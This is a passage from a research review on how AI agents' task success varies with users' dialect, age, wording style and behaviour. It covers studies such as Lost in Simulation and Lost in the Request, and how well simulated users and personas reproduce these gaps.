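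The two studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues' figure includes every improvement after editing, including those from setting a question in another country. The other figure includes only failures that an AI model attributed to the translation or the grader. GAIA also depends heavily on exact answers, so one mistranslated word in the answer key can cause every agent's answer to be marked wrong.

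The studies' estimates of the remaining gap are closer to each other. Claude Opus 4.7's gap on single attempts was 14.0 points, of which 55%, or about 8 points, remains. After Kim and colleagues' corrections, the average gaps were 8 to 19 points. Both figures are rough, and the first may include some ordinary unreliability, but together with the Japanese results they make it unlikely that bad tests explain the whole gap.

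All of this evidence comes from widely spoken languages such as German, Hindi and Japanese. None of these studies separated the agent's mistakes from flaws in the test for a low-resource language such as Khmer or Telugu, where translations are probably worse and AI graders less consistent.

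## Do dialect and age affect success, and do simulated users show it?

Speakers of different dialects of English can take the same test without translation, so mistranslated requests and answer keys cannot distort the comparison. The main evidence comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, January 2026), which compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety spoken mainly by African Americans. AAVE has its own consistent grammatical rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the examples "she fun", which leaves out a form of "to be", and "he be walking to school", meaning he regularly walks there.

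### Same tasks, different success rates

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for nearly every combination of American dialect and age band, and about 40 people aged 18 to 34 in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Everyone attempted four of the 18 shop tasks with the same agent, GPT-4o. One task was Yusuf's exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat, with a code in place of his name.

| Age | Standard American English | AAVE | Gap |
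|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points |

Older speakers of Standard American English did slightly better than younger ones, while older AAVE speakers did worse than younger ones. The dialect gap was statistically significant in both of the older bands. However, the researchers fitted a separate model for each band, so they tested whether there was a gap at each age, not whether it grew with age. The oldest AAVE group also had only 22 people and 88 attempts in total. It is plausible that the gap widens with age, but this is much less certain than the overall gap.

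The agent succeeded on 46.2% of attempts in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. All three rates fall between those of the two American groups of the same age, and the differences between countries were not significant. But the study had only about 40 people per country, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points. It also included only people who considered themselves at least proficient in English.

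The types of error help show where the dialect gap occurs. One attempt can contain several types, so the columns do not add up to the failure rate.

| Share of attempts with this error | Standard American English | AAVE | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong arguments | 25.2% | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Omission | 18.5% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Unwanted action | 9.5% | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| Missing or wrong information in the agent's replies | 16.2% | 15.5% | 31.4% |

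Most of the difference comes from errors in an action's arguments, such as which replacement item to order. The agent usually chose the right kind of action for AAVE speakers but got these details wrong more often. Among people aged 55 and over, it made such errors in 45.8% of attempts with AAVE speakers and 23.2% with speakers of Standard American English.

Yet the conversations were similar in length and tone. In both groups they lasted about 15 turns, users wrote about 12 or 13 words per message, and about 19% of users' messages contained a polite expression. A developer who monitored only these measures would have missed the gap.

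### Is dialect the cause?

The dialect groups were also racial groups, and the researchers left out people who described their everyday English as a mixture of the two dialects. The gap could therefore reflect dialect or another difference between Black and White participants that the statistical adjustment did not cover. A third group, of Black speakers of Standard American English, would have helped separate these explanations.

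The researchers also asked people how they usually speak, but did not report how often dialect features appeared in their messages. Some AAVE speakers may write to a shop in standard English. If most of the AAVE speakers in the study did so, grammar could not explain much of the gap. Counting the features would show whether the agent failed more often on messages with more of them. Rewriting messages to change only the grammar could isolate its effect.

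GPT-4o, the only agent in the study, dates from May 2024, so the 11.2-point gap should not be quoted as a figure for current agents. No published study appears to have repeated the dialect comparison with a newer agent. In the nearest study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people in the United States carried out 165 shop and airline tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, but the study did not compare dialects. Better agents probably make fewer argument errors for everyone, but it is unknown whether they close the gap. The language studies give some reason for doubt, since stronger models in those studies often kept a gap of similar proportions.

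### How older people phrase requests

In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied age through the way older people word requests. They interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China about what they would like an agent to do on their phones, and collected 249 requests. About a fifth described a problem or a wish without naming an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Others referred to what was on the screen, such as "Screenshot this page." The best of nine systems, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 49.8% of the tasks.

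No younger people took part, so that figure doesn't show a difference between age groups. The researchers compared the requests with another benchmark's instructions, which are much more explicit than ordinary speech, so younger people might also phrase their requests indirectly.

To measure the effect of wording, Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct commands and ran both versions under the same conditions. AutoGLM, an agent that operates phones, completed 37 tasks with the original wording and 61 with the commands. Qwen3-VL-Flash went from 23 to 46.

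Rewriting helped even with the 18 requests that were already clear and explicit. One system's successes on these rose from 5 to 9, and the other's from 3 to 7. When a request was incomplete, rewriting may also have supplied details that the agent would otherwise have had to guess. Still, the tasks were possible and the agents had the skills to do many more of them, so the difficulty of operating a phone cannot explain all the failures.

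### Does a user's mistake excuse the agent?

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of them, the agent alone for 24.5%, and both for 11.1%. In 45 failed conversations with simulated users, they blamed the simulated user for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. They did not report these figures separately by dialect, so it is unknown whether AAVE speakers made more mistakes than other participants.

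Another analysis attributes a far smaller share of failures to users. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) examined 483 conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study and put that share at 21%. Its figures imply that the agent caused about half of the failures and faults in the test about a quarter. An AI model assigned most of the labels, after a researcher had reviewed three batches of 100 and corrected only one label in the last batch.

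The difference probably has several causes. Zhou and colleagues had already discarded conversations in which participants played their role badly, which would remove many user errors. The agent was also newer, and the categories were different. Because the share of blame assigned to users can be 62% or 21% depending on such choices, it is a weak basis for dismissing a gap.

Some user mistakes arise only because the study assigns people a goal. In one of the 18 tasks, a customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The instructions list four solutions to try in order: split the payment, cancel the most expensive item, switch everything to cheaper versions, or cancel the whole order. A participant who skips one of them may fail the task, but a real customer who did the same would be making a different choice. If AAVE speakers misread these instructions more often,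 part of the gap would come from the test. Asking participants to explain the goal in their own words before they start would help detect this.

Other mistakes are ones any real customer could make, such as leaving out a detail or approving a change without noticing an error. An agent can prevent many of these by asking a question or describing the change plainly before making it. Some apparent mistakes are ordinary ways of speaking. A customer who says the sound is too low is asking for more volume, so an agent that treats the remark as a general question has misunderstood a clear request.

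A developer can fairly attribute an individual failure to a customer giving the wrong order number, but that does not explain why one group would have more such failures on the same tasks. The developer may be able to reduce these failures by changing how the agent asks for order numbers.

Excluding user errors from the success rate can hide a gap between groups, just as unrecorded failures can. If raters blame the user whenever the agent misunderstands a message, the group the agent misunderstands most often will appear better served than it is.

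A report should count every failure in the success rate and list the causes separately. Raters who know the user's dialect should help assign those causes, since other raters may call a message unclear when they are unfamiliar with its grammar.

Users and graders may also disagree about whether an attempt failed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged that 70.6% of the attempts the grader marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as passes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some participants may have missed an error, and others may have been satisfied with an outcome that the answer key did not allow.

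### Would a simulated user have revealed the dialect gap?

A standard simulated user has no particular dialect, so it produces one success rate for all users. On the 18 tasks, that rate was 50.0%, close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English but 10.6 points above the 39.4% for AAVE speakers. A tester who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the success rate for AAVE speakers and missed the gap between the two groups.

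Seshadri and colleagues also compared people with simulated users at each of the six levels of difficulty. Their calibration error is the weighted mean of the absolute differences:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here h is the success rate with people at one level, s is the rate with simulated users at that level, and w is the share of people's attempts at that level. A calibration error of zero means a perfect match. At the hardest level, simulated users never succeeded, but American participants succeeded on 30.8% of attempts, a difference of 30.8 points. At the level where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time, a difference of 21 points. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

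Some of this error is chance, because each group made a limited number of attempts. Even a simulation that matched a group's true success rates exactly would show an average error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts at each level. With a success rate of 40%, that is about 5 points for 68 attempts and 10 points for 15. AAVE speakers made about 68 attempts per level, so chance does not explain their error of 20.3 points. But the oldest AAVE speakers made only about 15, so their error of 20.5 points is much less certain.

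The simulated rates are uncertain too, because they come from only five runs per task. If simulated users really succeed on a task 20% of the time, they will still fail all five runs about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The task then lands in the 0% level, and people seem to do surprisingly well on it. The reverse happens at the top of the scale. This probably inflates the calibration error for both dialect groups, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

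The difference between batches of human conversations is a more realistic target for simulator error than zero. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate batches on the same tasks and used a similar measure with five levels of difficulty. The batches differed by 8.1 points. Of the 16 simulating models in their main results, GPT-4o came closest to people, with an error of 9.6 points, and GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2. A good simulator can therefore predict success for a general group of participants almost as well as another batch of people can, but these results don't show how well it does so for AAVE speakers.

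### How much depends on which model plays the user?

In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the model that simulated the user moved GPT-4o's success rate by almost 9 points. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a wider range. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and used seven models to play the user in 375 tasks. The average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and on the shop tasks alone from 58.8% to 88.6%, a difference of 29.8 points. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per model, so some of that is chance, but the range is more than twice the dialect gap. Using different simulating models for two user groups could therefore create a gap between the groups or hide an existing one.

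Simulated users also behave differently from people, usually in ways that help the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. Simulated users asked questions about twice as often as people did. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

In one example, a customer wants to return an air purifier. A person gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for identification, could not identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied in complete sentences and finished in three turns. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people, at up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%.

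Simulated users often volunteer information too early. Jain and Sandhu found that the models they tested broke their instructions most often in this way. It barely changed the agent's success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful attempts. Volunteering details early could matter when comparing dialects, because if the simulated user supplies every detail in the opening message, the test skips some of the exchanges in which misunderstandings can arise.

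*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in *τ-bench* is meant to end the conversation only once its goal has been met. It cannot lose patience and give up. If one group of real users gives up sooner than others, perhaps because automated systems have served them badly before, this kind of simulation will not show it.

### Can a persona represent a group?

An obvious remedy is to give the model that simulates users a persona, a description of the person it should play. Seshadri and colleagues tried this for three countries, adding a typical first name and a large city from each country to the model's instructions.

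| Country | Success with people | Success with persona | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46.2% | 55.6% | −7.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 51.1% | +8.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 47.8% | +0.5 points |

The simulation overestimated success in all three countries. For India, adding the persona raised the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 55.6%, further from the human rate, yet the calibration error fell. This can happen because the researchers regrouped the tasks by difficulty after each test, so the calibration errors before and after are based on different sets of tasks. They reported no test of an AAVE persona, although AAVE speakers had the lowest success rate.

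They also told the simulated user to be less polite. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. More realistic politeness is unlikely to explain this difference, because the two groups were equally polite. The instruction also lowered the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, which is closer to the rate for AAVE speakers and further from the rate for Standard American English speakers.

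With the new instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, which the researchers took as a sign that prompt wording matters. But about as many could have changed by chance, since a task that succeeds half the time will get a different score in a second set of five runs about three times in four.

A simulated user with an AAVE persona would also have to write like an AAVE speaker. De Timmerman and colleagues gave three versions of small 2025 models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAVE speakers, and asked for the next turn 50 times per excerpt. A program found at least one of five grammatical features of the dialect in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns, depending on the version, compared with 14% of the speakers' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on was the best of the three at recognising the features but used them least.

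The human figure comes from only 100 turns, and the prompt did not mention dialect. But asking for the dialect could increase stereotyping. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which telling a model to match a speaker's variety of English had this effect. A simulated AAVE speaker could therefore sound too standard or like a caricature, and neither would be a fair test of the agent.

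More detailed instructions about behaviour do not reliably make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But it expressed too much doubt, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

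*Back in Style* (2026) compares personas that describe an identity with personas that specify how often the simulated user should show each stylistic feature. Specifying these rates makes it easier to check whether the model followed its instructions, but the rates can represent a real group only if they come from observing its members.

Kantharuban and Mueller tested personas derived from real conversations. People had succeeded on 61% of the tasks. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the user without a persona, the agent succeeded on 70%. Two existing persona methods lowered that to 39% and 50%, while their own method left it at 70%. Their method did better with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, raising success from 40% without a persona to 73%.

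Their most relevant result for group comparisons comes from pairs of people who attempted the same task, where one succeeded and the other failed. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, personas based on the two people produced different results for only 27% of these pairs under the new method. Without any persona, when only chance could separate the two attempts, the figure was 30%. The personas made the simulated users write more like people, but they did not capture what made one person succeed and another fail. Because the method did not reproduce these differences between individuals, it is unlikely to reproduce a gap between groups.

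Personas can also produce gaps that nobody has observed in people. In *From Simulation to Strategy* (2025), a small Llama model played customers of different ages, genders and occupations in 9,000 conversations with a sales agent. The agent succeeded most often with adults and least often with teenagers, and the differences between age groups were statistically significant. This shows that the Llama model acts differently when told a different age, but not whether real teenagers would respond the same way.

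In an earlier study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara attached short biographies of invented users to the questions they gave chatbots. They found that chatbots could refuse more often when the biography described a less-educated person who was not a native English speaker. The study tested question answering, so it does not show how often an agent would complete a task for such a person.

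### When is simulation useful, and how can testers check it?

In Jain and Sandhu's tests, simulating the user's side of a conversation cost between 0.6 and 18 cents, whereas each participant in *Lost in Simulation* needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A tester can also repeat a simulated conversation many times and use the same instructions with every new version of an agent. People learn from their first attempt, so they cannot repeat a task under the same conditions.

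Simulation can work well for comparing agents. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), a 2025 study called *SimulatorArena* found that simulated users with profiles ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. A ranking can be right even if the simulation overestimates every assistant by 10 points. Similarly, a simulation could measure a gap between groups correctly if its error were the same for both. But in *Lost in Simulation*, the simulation's estimate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and 10.6 points too high for AAVE speakers.

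Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. They also advise evaluating the simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. To compare groups, people from every group need to complete the smaller set of tasks. The tester can then check whether the simulation reproduces the size and direction of the gap between groups, and whether the agent makes the same kinds of error with simulated users as with real ones. A persona that often fails because it is confused about its goal might match the success rate of AAVE speakers without resembling them.

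Checks that measure only realism can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes a test in which researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing sets of checks caught at most six of the ten, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had designed those checks in response to these gaps. Jain and Sandhu add that a simulated user can follow its instructions faithfully and still underrepresent dialects and accessibility needs.

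The human data also need checking. Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to filter out participants who had not played their role properly. In a sample of 51 conversations, the filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If such a filter wrongly classifies dialect as careless writing, it will remove the people whose results the simulation is supposed to match. Testers should therefore publish the rejection rate for each group.

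## Does rewording a request change what the agent does?

Rewording a request can change whether an agent completes the task, even when the meaning stays the same. In *ElderBench*, agents did better on older people's requests after researchers rewrote them as short commands, but the commands may also have supplied missing details. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen and colleagues took more care to keep the content fixed. They reworded requests to email assistants and checked that each new version still asked for the same thing.

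### One request in several wordings

They varied five features of style: directness, formality, length, emotion and grammatical correctness. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each request in ten versions, two opposite ones for each feature. Four of these (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) were controls without a distinctive style. The invented examples below show a plain request and how it might look in the other six styles.

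| Style | Request |
|---|---|
| Plain | Forward Dana Cole's email about the March invoice to Priya. |
| Indirect | Priya still hasn't seen Dana Cole's email about the March invoice, and I'd like her to have it. |
| Formal | Would you be able to forward Dana Cole's email about the March invoice to Priya? |
| Casual | hey can u fwd dana cole's email abt the march invoice to priya thx |
| Verbose | I've just come out of a two-hour meeting and my desk is a mess, but before I forget, can you forward Dana Cole's email about the March invoice to Priya, because after lunch I won't get round to anything. |
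| Emotional | Priya needs Dana Cole's March invoice email forwarded now, I can't be the one holding this up again |
| Ungrammatical | Dana Cole email about March invoice, to Priya you forward? |

The model wrote six candidate rewordings for each marked style, each taking a different approach. For example, an indirect request might state a wish, mention something the writer can't find, or report that somebody else has asked. From the candidates that kept every number, a program picked the one whose opening words had appeared least often, so that no style would be reduced to one stock phrase. An AI judge then checked meaning and style and, for most of the marked styles, whether a real person might have typed the text. Two authors agreed on that last question for 80% of a sample.

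A program produced the versions in Indian English, Colloquial Singapore English, Black South African English and Nigerian English by applying grammar rules that linguists have documented for each variety. For example, Indian English uses "-ing" forms with more verbs, as in "I am wanting this email forwarded." The program hid details such as usernames and times before it changed the grammar, then put them back.

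### What rewording cost

The study used three benchmarks:

- *EnronQA* consists of questions about real emails from the energy company Enron. The assistant searches one person's inbox, reads the five emails that match best and answers in a sentence. Chen and colleagues used 400 questions.
- *ToolTalk* tests an agent with 28 tools. The study used its 50 hard conversations, which contain 194 user messages. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action.
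- *WorkBench* simulates an office. The study used its 90 email tasks, and the grader checks the end state.

The main model, GPT-5.6 Terra, attempted each version of the ToolTalk and WorkBench tasks three times. The table shows how many percentage points it gained or lost compared with the original wording. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
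| Success with original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | **−3.2** | **−22.4** | **−10.7** |
| Formal | −1.0 | **−13.9** | **−12.2** |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | **−3.0** | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | **−8.5** |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | **−9.3** | −4.1 |
| Indian English | **−3.9** | **−14.7** | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | **−2.6** | **−8.7** | **−7.0** |
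| Black South African English | **−2.7** | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | **−2.7** | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Indirect wording was the only style that lowered success on all three benchmarks. On WorkBench, the agent failed about 9% of tasks with the original wording and 20% with indirect wording. Formal wording had a similar effect there, while casual wording made no significant difference on any benchmark. Users who type in lowercase with abbreviations may therefore get better results than users who write formally.

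The losses on ToolTalk look larger partly because its scoring is stricter. A single missed tool call makes the whole conversation a failure, and a conversation has about four user messages on average. With indirect wording, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points, about half the fall in the conversation success rate.

Indirect wording also lowered the other two models' success rates on ToolTalk, by 19.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.3 points for Kimi K2.6. Terra had the highest success rate with the original wording, but it also had more results that changed significantly than either other model. As a share of successful conversations, though, Terra's loss from indirect wording was about 43%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4 mini and 36% for Kimi.

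### Required actions that the agent skipped

Agents did worse on reworded requests mostly because they left out actions they should have taken. On ToolTalk, Terra made significantly fewer of the required calls with indirect and formal wording, but its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. With formal wording on WorkBench, the share of tasks with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2% (from 1 to about 33 of 270 attempts). Unwanted changes fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, at least partly because an agent that makes no tool calls can't make unwanted changes.

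Indirect wording led to omissions in a different way. On WorkBench, the agent nearly always did something, but its calls matched the correct ones less closely and more often left the mailbox in the wrong state. A poorer match doesn't always mean failure. Casual wording reduced the match even more than indirect wording did but barely changed the success rate, presumably because the agent found other ways to reach the same result.

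The benchmarks may exaggerate the harm from these omissions. An agent might respond to the hint about Priya by asking "Shall I forward it to her?", which a real user could answer with one short reply. ToolTalk resets the conversation before each turn, so the agent gets no credit for acting one message later. WorkBench also counts a question without a tool call as a failure. To distinguish agents that were being cautious from agents that neglected the request, a tester would have to count the attempts that ended in a reasonable question and let a user answer it.

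Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse when a sentence hides the main request. They used grammar-analysis software to measure how often the main verb of the original ("forward", in the example) was still the main verb after rewriting. On ToolTalk, it was in 5% of the indirect versions, 27% of the formal ones and 55% of the casual ones. The explanation fits those three styles but not the verbose requests. On WorkBench, the original verb remained the main verb slightly less often in verbose requests than in formal ones, yet verbose wording lowered performance by only 1.9 points.

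Another possible explanation is that the formal rewording turned some commands into requests for information. The model that produced the formal versions followed instructions written for questions about an email, which recommended openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "I wanted to check...". An agent could reasonably answer "Could you please confirm that Priya has Dana Cole's email?" without forwarding anything. The AI judge may have missed the change because it was instructed to check whether both versions asked for the same information. If many of the 33 or so attempts without a tool call began with such a request, the effect of formality itself is smaller than 12.2 points. Reading the requests in those attempts would show whether this happened.

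On EnronQA, the search step caused most of the harm from verbose wording. Verbose wording lowered Terra's score by 26.0 points with a keyword search, but by only 3.0 points with a newer method that learns how much weight to give each word. Among questions whose email the keyword search had found with the original wording, it still found the right email for 95.7% of the least padded quarter of requests, but for only 44.6% of the most padded quarter. Developers can therefore fix much of this problem by changing the search method, without changing the model.

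Users may not realise that a search has failed. Even with the newer method, the five emails that Terra read sometimes did not include the right one, and Terra still answered confidently in 176 of 237 such cases.

### How far can the rewrites be trusted?

The 22.4-point loss from indirect wording on ToolTalk (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 35.4) is too large to be a side effect of rewriting. Some smaller losses are less convincing, because even the control that shortened requests caused a 9.0-point loss on ToolTalk. That is more than the loss from Singapore English and nearly as much as the loss from ungrammatical wording. The 42 comparisons for Terra were also not corrected for multiple testing, although 16 were significant and chance alone would produce about two.

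Only 64 of the 90 indirect requests on WorkBench passed the checks, mostly because the hints often left out which record the agent should change. Yet the detailed results list all 90 tasks for this style. If the 26 that failed were included, part of the 10.7-point loss comes from requests that no longer asked for the same thing.

Another limitation is that a language model wrote the reworded requests, which may not match how people write. The instructions for casual wording required lowercase throughout and recommended abbreviations such as "u" and "lmk". For ungrammatical wording, the model had to write as a second-language speaker who makes "systematic learner mistakes". Real learners might make fewer or different mistakes, so the 9.3-point loss on ToolTalk is not an estimate for any real group of learners.

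Zheng and colleagues compared the effect of wording with that of other disruptions and found that confusing tool results caused the most failures. They gave seven models tasks that needed a single tool call and changed one part of the process at a time. In some tests, they made the request indirect, vague, cluttered or self-contradictory. In others, the request stayed the same but the tool returned incomplete or misleading results. Unlike Chen and colleagues' rewrites, vague and contradictory requests change what the agent knows, so failures on them are weaker evidence of a problem with style.

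### Rewritten dialects and real speakers

The program that produced the four varieties of English inserted each variety's features at the maximum rate, which Chen and colleagues describe as a deliberate worst case. People use such features far less consistently. In De Timmerman and colleagues' recordings, for example, only 14% of AAVE speakers' turns contained any of the five features.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Black South African English made no difference to Terra's average on ToolTalk but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 18.0 points. Kimi had no significant loss with any of the four varieties on either benchmark it was tested on. With only 50 conversations, the ranking of the varieties is uncertain. The confidence interval for Terra's loss with Indian English runs from 4.7 to 25.3 points.

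Indian English had the largest loss of the four on ToolTalk, but when Seshadri and colleagues tested real people in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the Indian participants had the highest success rate, although the difference wasn't significant. The agents and tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show why a loss on rewritten text is a poor predictor of how an agent will perform for people from the country whose English the text imitates. Those people choose how to write to a shop's agent and can rephrase when it misunderstands them.

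Rewriting is better suited to showing whether an agent is sensitive to grammar at all, because only the grammar changes. To estimate the size of the loss more realistically, a tester could count how often speakers use each grammatical feature when they write to agents and insert features at that rate. Testing at several rates would also show whether a few features are harmless or whether the first one causes most of the loss.

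### From a style effect to a gap between groups

The earlier example of hinting involved a single style. When people use several styles, a tester can calculate a group's overall success rate by multiplying the agent's success rate for each style by the share of the group's requests in that style, then adding the results:

group's success rate = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + u₃s₃ + …

Here u is the share of the group's requests in a style and s is the agent's success rate with that style. All the numbers in this example are invented:

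| Style | Agent's success rate | Share of group A's requests | Share of group B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Formal | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Indirect | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Group A's success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 76%. Group B's is 0.4 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 71%. Indirect wording accounts for 4 points of the 5-point gap, because it lowers the success rate by 20 points and group B uses it in 30% of requests, compared with 10% for group A. Formal wording accounts for the other point.

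A large style effect can therefore produce a small gap between groups. If indirect wording lowers performance by 22.4 points, as it did on ToolTalk, and one group's share of indirect requests is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the gap is about 2 points. A gap of 11.2 points, like the one between Seshadri and colleagues' two American dialect groups, would require a 50-percentage-point difference in those shares. Such a difference seems unlikely, although the two studies used different agents and tasks.

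The calculation assumes that the agent's success rate for each style is the same in both groups. If its success rate with group B's indirect requests were 50% instead of 60%, group B's overall rate would fall to 68% and the gap would grow to 8 points. This could happen if group B's hints relied on expressions that the agent couldn't interpret.

It also puts every request into one category, but a request can be both formal and indirect. Chen and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show whether the losses from two features add up when a request has both. A tester could treat "formal and indirect" as a separate style and measure it directly. People may also hint more when they ask for something awkward or complicated. If so, the tester needs a success rate and a usage share for each combination of style and task.

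Nobody appears to have published the usage shares, which is the biggest obstacle. *ElderBench* comes closest. Hints make up about a fifth of its requests, but it has no younger group for comparison. Filling in the table for a real agent would take a sample of requests, labeled by style and type of task, from people who have stated their group. The sample should include later messages too, because someone whose hint fails may try a plain command next, and counting only opening messages would then overstate the loss.

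### Impatient and sceptical users

Users differ in behaviour as well as writing style. An impatient person may write curtly, but may also skip the agent's questions or give up halfway. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with simulated users and found that making those users slightly more impatient, incoherent or sceptical could sharply reduce an agent's performance.

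Their work also covers how users behave over a whole conversation, which rewording a request leaves out, but it is less controlled. If an impatient user never gives the order number, the agent has less information, and part of the drop in performance would occur with any agent. A tester can separate missing information from the agent's own errors by checking whether the user supplied every necessary fact before the agent failed.

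*AgentWorld* (2026) builds personalities from five scores between 0 and 1, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Testers can add other traits, such as patience or skill with technology, and can invent a population of mostly impatient users. Such a population is useful for finding weaknesses, but it represents a real group only if somebody has measured the traits of that group's members.

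A simulated user's personality can also affect results more than a real person's does. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations, in which the user and the AI system had partly conflicting goals, with a study in which people talked to AI agents configured in the same way. Personality had much weaker effects among the people, who were more sensitive than the simulated users to the AI system's visible qualities. If an agent does worse when a simulated user turns impatient, that is a reason to test it with impatient people, but not yet a measurement of how badly it serves them.

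### When the outcome is a price

In most of these tests an attempt either succeeds or fails, but a negotiation can also go well or badly by degrees. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota on their behalf. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents.

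A seller who made no deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer who made no deal could get one from a dealer for $22,000. At a price of $19,500, the buyer gained $2,500 and the seller $1,500. Without a deal, both gained nothing. Everyone earned a bonus based on their gains, which rules out differing goals as a common explanation for unequal results.

The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. The writers' recorded characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings of their instructions (lists of numbers that represent a text) explained 63%. Much of what made instructions effective was therefore unrelated to those characteristics. Better models made little difference.

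According to *Agentic Interactions*, the gender and personality of the people who instructed the agents helped predict the results, even though the agents had no information about them. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent effectively "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Unlike Chen and colleagues' rewrites, the instructions differed in strategy as well as style, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from wording. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, a 2025 study of a competition between agents that people had instructed, found that warmth was associated with better outcomes.

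A success rate would miss most of these differences. In an invented example, group A's agents close 90% of their deals as buyers and save $2,000 on each, while group B's close 95% and save $1,500. Group B has the higher success rate but saves an average of $1,425 per attempt, compared with $1,800 for group A. For tasks like this, a report needs the average gain with failed deals counted as zero, the share of deals that failed, and the spread of gains within each group. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so a group whose agents bargain badly may be paying for another group's savings.

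Users may not notice such a gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, and AI agents then bargained for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people took part and that stronger models negotiated better prices, but people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out. That difference came from the models, not from people's instructions. But in both experiments each person saw only their own deals, so asking users whether they were satisfied would be a poor way to find out whether one group pays more.

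## How well do agents work for blind and low-vision users?

Most blind people operate a computer with a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display, one item at a time. An agent that takes over a long search through menus could save them a lot of work. How useful it is depends on whether it can finish the task, whether it can work through assistive technology when it has to, and whether the person can follow and correct what it does. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, so they need separate measurements.

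### Can the agent finish the task?

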